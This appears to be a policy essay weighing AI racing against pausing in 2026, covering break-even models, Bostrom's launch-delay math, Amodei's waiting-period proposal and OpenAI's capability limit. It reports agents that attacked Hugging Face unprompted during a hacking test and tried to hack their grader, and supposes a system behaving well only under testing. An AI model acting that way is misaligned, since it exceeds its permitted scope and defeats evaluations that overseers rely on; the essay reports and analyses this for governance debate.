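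They also do not want a pause. They consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that further research might show the risk is zero. They want governments to make society more resilient and help useful AI spread, but oppose restricting who can have powerful models. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into such restrictions later, at greater cost and with less effect.

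Doubt about AGI doesn't always lead to another race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, conclude that the contest with China is neither a real race nor worth running. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in the technology. Some people who don't share that doubt also oppose slowing down. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says they are probably right about policy, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up.

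Longer timelines haven't produced more support for a halt, partly because people who doubt AGI is near usually also doubt that it is dangerous. In the break-even example, someone who puts the risk of losing control at 5% would need a halt to have a 60% chance of success before attempting one, even if AGI were decades away. A later date strengthens the case for negotiation mainly for people who still expect superintelligence and fear it.

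In principle, an adoption race is compatible with a pause. Companies could sell existing models to every hospital and ministry without training more capable ones, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project's proposed domestic pause would allow. In practice, the two conflict. Horowitz and Kahn admit that some of the best measures for keeping American leadership, including research funding and more electricity, would also bring more advanced systems sooner.

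### Choosing between racing and a halt without knowing the date

A government in late 2026 has to decide what to do without knowing whether superintelligence will come soon or much later. The break-even formula can include this uncertainty by using two possible dates, each with its own chance of a successful halt and its own risk from racing. The other invented numbers stay the same.

| | Chance that a halt succeeds | Risk of losing control in a race | Value of racing | Value of attempting a halt |
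|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near date | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Far date | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.775 |

If the near date is correct, an attempt at a halt costs 0.04 compared with racing. If the far date is correct, the attempt gains 0.055. With p as the probability of the near date, attempting a halt is better when:

0.055 × (1 − p) > 0.04 × p, or p < 0.58

The government should therefore attempt a halt unless the near date is more than about 58% likely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts before 2028. Two officials using different forecasts from that range could reach opposite conclusions from the same table. If China is also likely to have caught up by the far date, as in the earlier example, the threshold rises to about 77%.

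The answer depends even more on how well prepared the government is. If preparation raises the chance of a successful halt at the near date from 0.1 to 0.2, attempting one at that date is worth 0.55, slightly more than racing. Attempting a halt is then better at either date, so the government can choose without a forecast.

On these numbers, preparing for a halt helps more than a perfect forecast. A government that knew the date could race if AGI was near, which would bring 0.54, or attempt a halt if it was far, which would bring 0.775. A government that had prepared would get 0.55 in the near case and 0.775 in the far case without knowing the date. The difference is tiny and preparation takes resources, but the comparison suggests that officials who are waiting for better forecasts might do more good by making a quick halt feasible.

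Several of the measures for a halt would help whenever AGI arrives. Better security at the labs protects an American lead in a race and removes one way to cheat during a halt. Independent auditors can inform a government that wants to slow its companies down or one that wants to know how far ahead they are. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that a good plan shouldn't depend on every small change in a forecast.

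However, the value of some plans depends on when AGI arrives. Researchers at Forethought think that detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if AGI comes soon. Building up AI safety research in China would take longer to pay off, and it would matter more if AGI comes later, when China is more likely to lead. A government with a limited budget has to divide it between such projects, and it can't do that sensibly without some estimate of when AGI is likely to arrive.

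### Agreeing in advance on what would justify a halt

A government could also decide now what evidence would make it act. It could then avoid an unnecessary halt without having to argue the question from scratch in an emergency.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan looked for evidence they would both accept. Cotra, who then advised the funder Open Philanthropy, worried that AI companies might automate their own research within a few years, before outsiders saw much change. Narayanan expected AI to transform the economy over decades, because it has to learn many tasks through real-world use.

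Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine a randomized trial showing that AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. He would rather control the supply of dangerous biological materials, and he hoped earlier tests would give a warning before AI reached that point. But he accepted that some form of pause could be justified if the trial was convincing and a pause would keep the capability from attackers. A pause on the leading companies would achieve little if anyone could download an equally capable model.

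Cotra and Narayanan came closest to agreement on automated research. Cotra described companies giving AI systems the authority of team leaders and letting them handle purchases and large sums of money. Narayanan said seeing this inside the companies would substantially change his views. Both therefore supported rules to make companies more transparent, and Narayanan thought such rules should come before any stronger restriction. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic provided some of the access they had in mind.

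Transparency is a modest first step for people who disagree about when AGI will arrive. It provides a warning if Cotra is right and imposes little burden if Narayanan is. Narayanan argued that restricting technology because of speculative risks would make governments lose their legitimacy, citing the opposition to a fairly weak Californian safety bill in 2024.

A trigger works only if the evidence arrives early enough and someone is obligated to act on it. In a fast intelligence explosion, the companies might reach superintelligence so soon after unusual delegation of work to AI that there would be no time to negotiate a treaty. Both governments would therefore have to negotiate the agreement for an international halt before the trigger is met.

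### Moving fast and pausing late

Bostrom also makes the decision depend on evidence, but he wants developers to reach AGI quickly before they pause, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favors speed because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. This reason doesn't depend on China or a deadline. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

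In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, they have about 1,400, which is how long people would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately and never launching it are the only choices, so an immediate launch increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below:

1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

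Waiting is often better than launching immediately, because safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the present death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom finds the delay that gives people the most years of life:

best delay = ln(starting risk × (m₀ + k) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)) ÷ k

For a starting risk of 40%, the formula gives these delays:

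| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 40% |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.6 years | 1% |

The best delay before building AGI is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If the research achieves almost nothing, people die while they wait and gain little, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough. People who care less about the distant future, or who are reluctant to risk the life they have, should wait somewhat longer. People who expect a much better life after AGI should usually wait less.

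Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have an AGI to study, because they could test the real system and use it as an assistant. Progress would slow once they had solved the easiest problems. On this view, time just after AGI is more valuable for safety than time before it. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for a few months or years, and in some it is worth hurrying to reach AGI.

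All these results count only the interests of people alive today. They compare the chance of extinction with those people's chance of a much longer life, and leave out the loss of later generations. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but he cites his earlier finding that a very long delay can be best for humanity as a whole if it makes extinction less likely. Someone who cares about future generations therefore can't rely on the 97% figure. Even when only people alive today count, Bostrom doesn't claim that the models support a particular policy, because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

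Bostrom's late pause, like Aschenbrenner's, requires a lead, and Bostrom thinks the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of their competitors. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they might both suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. That would be difficult to arrange at the last moment, so a country that wants to move fast and then pause has to prepare the agreement while it is still moving fast.

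Bostrom also models tests that show whether a system is safe. The model starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Leaving aside any safety work between tests, one pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. The tests can identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The calculation would fail if a dangerous system recognized the tests and behaved well during them.

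### Forecasts that change the date

Forecasting early AGI can help bring it about. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus accuses people who warned that AGI was near of speeding up the development they wanted to slow. An investor who comes to believe that AGI is two years away, but not that it is dangerous, has a reason to put more money into building it.

A forecast may have only a small effect on when AGI arrives. In the effective-compute model with c = 5 and a = 3, suppose that excitement about a forecast raises the growth of computing power from fivefold to sixfold a year. AGI would arrive about eight months sooner if it had been ten years away, and about six weeks sooner if it had been two years away. A forecast of AGI within two years leaves little time for faster growth to bring the date forward, but years of such forecasts could have a larger cumulative effect.

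The evidence that forecasts have had this effect is mixed. Politicians have repeated them. Horowitz and Kahn quote Senator Richard Blumenthal, who told a hearing in September 2024 that AGI was "here and now" and that the latest prediction was one to three years. But AI companies were also attracting money because their products sold well, and the commissioners who proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI gave no date for its arrival. Forecasters who keep quiet would also deprive governments of a warning they might need.

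The claim that there is no time for a halt may be more self-fulfilling than the timeline forecast. In the two-date example, an unprepared government that expects the near date is better off racing. If it therefore never builds the means to verify a halt, a halt remains as unlikely as it assumed, even though preparation would have made one worth attempting.

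## Short timelines as a reason to slow down

Amodei and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AGI about as soon as Aschenbrenner does, yet by late 2026 they all wanted AI development to slow down. Their case has four steps:

1. AI systems that could cause a catastrophe are probably only a few years away.
2. Developers don't yet know how to control such systems reliably.
3. Extra time for safety work is worth most just before those systems arrive.
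4. Developers can slow down without losing the lead to a less careful rival.

If all four hold, developers should slow down now.

Aschenbrenner accepts most of this, including a possible stop during the intelligence explosion. But he wants the United States to build a larger lead first, and in his timetable the explosion begins in 2028 or 2029. Someone who shares all his beliefs about the technology could still want to slow down in 2026, either because the explosion seems to be starting early or the present lead seems large enough.

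Step 3 is less obvious than the first two. A one-year pause delays every later model by a year, but it gives researchers an extra year to study only the models that exist when it begins. Suppose a year of studying weak models removes 5% of the risk of losing control, while a year of studying models close to the dangerous level removes 40% of it. If the risk starts at 40%, the early pause lowers it to 38% and the late pause to 24%. These numbers are invented, and they cover only research that needs advanced models. Governments can write laws and negotiate treaties without such models.

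Better models can also do some of the safety research. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, describes an Anthropic project in which AI models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. The comparison was small, and the problem had a measurable score, which many safety problems lack.

Step 3 depends most on the forecast. If dangerous systems were 20 years away, the same reasoning would support slowing down later instead of now, because a country that uses up its lead too early may have none left when the most informative models exist. A developer can avoid relying on a date by slowing down when its models reach a certain level of ability, but it then needs a good way to measure that ability.

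### Delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments act on this reasoning. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production. Checks on data centres, and the threat of losing those centres, would deter cheating.

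During the delay, AI that falls short of superintelligence continues to transform the economy. In the paper's economic model, the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s. That would require growth of about 70% a year for ten years, far more than any large economy has ever sustained. If the model is even roughly right, a slowdown could still bring much of the wealth that opponents of a halt fear losing.

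The authors recommend the scenario but do not predict it. They call it "the least bad plan we currently know of" and claim only that it is plausible enough to aim for.

The plan makes sense if AI is about to improve itself rapidly, but it is harder to defend if self-improvement stalls. Suppose automated researchers need far more chips than companies can buy, so that superintelligence would not have arrived before 2045 anyway. The two governments would then have accepted inspections and limits on robots to prevent something that wasn't about to happen. Slow progress would also produce much less new wealth to make the restrictions tolerable. Either government might leave the deal, and both might be reluctant to sign another when they needed one. Limits that depended on measured capabilities would reduce this problem, because they would restrict little while progress was slow.

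A reader of the announcement objected that the scenario seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will believe there is a race to superintelligence and will treat AI as part of their policy on China. The reader thinks most politicians see AI and China as unrelated issues. The reader also asked why a government that feared superintelligence wouldn't simply take over the AI companies under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers over private industry for national defence. A takeover would create something close to Aschenbrenner's national project, but its purpose would be to slow AI development.

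The schedule is also tight. The next president would take office in January 2029, and even New START took 11 months to negotiate. In October 2026 Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%. If he is right, a deal left to the next president has roughly an even chance of coming too late.

### How Amodei came to favour slowing down

At the start of 2026, Amodei did not support slowing down. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January essay about the dangers of powerful AI, he argued that others would go ahead with it whatever one developer did. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi read this as a commitment to racing. He agreed with Amodei about export controls but thought Amodei's adversarial view of China was unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

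Anthropic made a similar case in its two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. It argued that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI. It thought they already had a substantial lead in computing power, and that their main task was to avoid squandering it by helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei worried more about the slowness of politics. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The Decoder reported that he still wanted an alliance of democracies to use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies. Around the same time, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

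By September, Amodei had changed his mind about the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. Second, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and it had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded them.

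The attack did little damage. But Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks it might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a large extrapolation from one incident, though he adds that less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

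By January 2026 his forecast of the date had hardly changed in a year, but during 2026 he changed his view of how fast AI would improve and how badly it might behave. In 2025 he had asked supporters of a pause for evidence of danger, and the attack on Hugging Face provided some.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn enough from current models that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

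This is a good argument about laboratory research, but the Future of Life Institute also wanted its 2023 pause to give governments and outside experts time to set up audits and safety rules. Amodei now also wants outside evaluators and new laws, and both would be further along if governments had started in 2023. It is unclear whether a six-month pause would have made them start.

His view of China changed much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever lost that belief, he writes, it would stop. He wants to keep the export controls while seeking an agreement with China on safety.

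Amodei still wants the United States to stay ahead, but he now thinks American companies should use some of their lead to make their systems safer. He made a similar suggestion in 2025, but for a country with a two-year lead. In the November essay, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a collection of hostile reactions on the website Freedom Bunker.

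### What a waiting period would slow down

Amodei proposes five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. The most direct limit on speed is a waiting period. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the other four:

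- Companies would assess the risks of a new model before they start training it or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and officials could block a dangerous one.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to that of employees.
- Officials could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards were too weak for its capabilities.

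Anthropic is already trying a shorter wait of 14 days, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

The effect of such a rule depends on how long each generation of AI would otherwise take to produce the next. If a generation takes g days and the waiting period adds W days, the number of generations in a year is:

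generations per year = 365 ÷ (g + W)

| Time per generation at full speed | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 14 days | 26.1 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

As long as each generation takes six months, a 14-day wait makes almost no difference. If AI could produce a successor in two weeks, the same wait would halve the pace, and a 90-day wait would cut it by almost nine tenths. The rule would therefore slow development most during an intelligence explosion, as would the AI Futures Project's proposal to keep new models out of AI research for nine months.

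The table shows the largest effect the rule could have. Companies could keep using older models for research during the wait, so work on the next generation wouldn't stop. The rule also limits how often a new model can help build another, but not how much each one improves on the last. If a single generation took AI from the level of a good researcher to far beyond any human, three generations a year would still be too many.

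Anthropic has also postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities. No incident prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports.

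Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic has continued its smaller research projects. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects these to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Because these projects continued, the delay is also an incomplete test of whether a company can stop without losing its lead.

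### The employees' letter and OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wrote that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

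The signatories wanted the tools to be ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, so a person who thinks AGI might be 15 years away could sign the request. The request also fits the earlier two-date example, in which preparing for a halt was worth slightly more than knowing when superintelligence would arrive.

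They turned to the government because no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

In September Altman said he was willing to accept slower progress to keep safety work ahead of capabilities, but that by pacing he did not mean stopping. He thought "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He expected to need the government's help mainly for international coordination. He argued that American companies could begin reassuring the public without a new law or an antitrust exemption.

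On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both for this limit and for continuing to build AI. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They would let the limit rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

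Amodei's waiting period limits how fast AI improves, whereas Altman and Brockman want to limit how capable it can be at a given time. They would also require developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold in a series. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can monitor what the model is doing. Neither rule is tied to a date, so both would work the same way whether a model reached the threshold in 2027 or 2040.

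They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which they call their closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

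Perplexity is a precise measure, but it misses some of what makes a model dangerous. GPT-4's large gains on METR's agent tests came partly from better tools, which do not improve a model's predictions of ordinary text. A regulator who watched only perplexity would have missed that part of the gains. Perplexity also depends on which text the developer uses and how the text is split into tokens. Altman and Brockman would combine it with other evaluations, which seems necessary.

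In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is close to the truth so far, since Altman and Brockman want society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence and have not suggested a figure. But they say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they also say that OpenAI's pause in September hurt its competitive position, and that they have to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. OpenAI will publish its models' perplexity over time, which would help set a common threshold if its competitors did the same.

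### Demands for a halt whatever the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case for a halt regardless of timelines. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems by training them and can't choose the goals that result. They expect a superintelligence made with anything like present methods to kill everyone, which would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. They think this outcome is much easier to predict than its timing, and they decline to name a year.

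Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop this research by treaty. They would have inspectors monitor even small collections of advanced chips. They suggest allowing people to have up to eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring, a limit low enough that almost no serious AI developer could work unobserved.

They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether people can learn to control superintelligence with a year or two of extra work. If they are right that nobody can, the time left before it arrives hardly affects the choice. In the first break-even example, raising the risk of losing control in a race to 95% lowers the break-even chance to less than 1%, so attempting a halt would still be better than racing even if a short timeline made it very unlikely to succeed. If Amodei is right that careful developers can make the risk very small, a permanent halt would give up the benefits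 of AI for little extra safety.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". A permanent ban goes further than the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which set conditions for lifting the prohibition.

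If superintelligence is decades away, banning it now costs companies little, as long as the law leaves weaker systems alone. But it is hard to decide where the ban should begin, because officials would have to stop a project before it produced a superintelligence. They would need to prohibit some weaker models or some kinds of research, and companies would resist any rule that covered products they could otherwise sell. American law also can't stop a Chinese company, so supporters of a ban still need an agreement with China or some other way to stop development there.

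### Governments and critics respond

The American government has been more willing to support voluntary measures than binding ones. In September Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei notes that it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. But a compulsory waiting period is the kind of control that Trump has since said he opposes. Bessent thinks American labs could slow down at any time, but he wants them to keep their advantage.

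Beijing has agreed to talk about AI but not to limit the speed of development, and it objects to the export controls that Amodei wants to keep. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that pacing is meant to preserve the American lead, since Amodei openly wants to preserve it.

Some critics think pacing would help China. The writer at Freedom Bunker sarcastically expressed confidence that China would adopt a speed limit too. A six-week delay at one company would not erase an American lead of six to 12 months, but a permanent rule could. If every generation of American models had to wait 60 to 90 days and Chinese companies kept working at full speed, the lead would be gone after two to six generations.

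That estimate is probably pessimistic, because if American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to learn from them. The waiting period also applies only to using new models in capability research, so American companies would keep making some progress. Still, a country that adopted the rule would need to check regularly how much of its lead remained.

Other critics find the plan too weak. Zvi thinks Amodei's objection about China applies to an American pause that China doesn't join, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's two other reasons against stopping, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, don't depend on what China does, so Zvi suspects Amodei would oppose even a universal pause. Zvi also sees no explanation of why Amodei believes people can build AI safely, or how he would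 discover he was wrong in time to stop.

Zvi supports the five principles but doubts they would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He expects Meta or xAI could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He also thinks the companies have fallen short of their promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Both objections are to weak enforcement, which a stricter law could address. A ban wouldn't remove the problem, because the officials enforcing it would need at least as much access.

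Suspicion of Anthropic's motives began before these proposals. Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic discussed slowing down in June, only days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier labs favour established companies that can afford many lawyers. He also objects that Amodei doesn't explain who would restrain the officials in charge. Amodei's rules would exempt companies far from the frontier, so Le Pogam's point about lawyers applies mainly to new companies that hope to reach it.

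Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, makes the most specific accusation. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the training delay. But it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its 26 October prospectus, where it also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The blogger objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. He doesn't think Anthropic invented the delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

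Anthropic may well benefit from looking responsible, but a measure that benefits a company can also make its systems safer. The lack of outside checks weakens the case for slowing down more, because a competitor won't give up part of its lead in return for a delay it can't confirm. Outside evaluators could help by seeing the training schedule in advance and reporting publicly whether the company kept to it.
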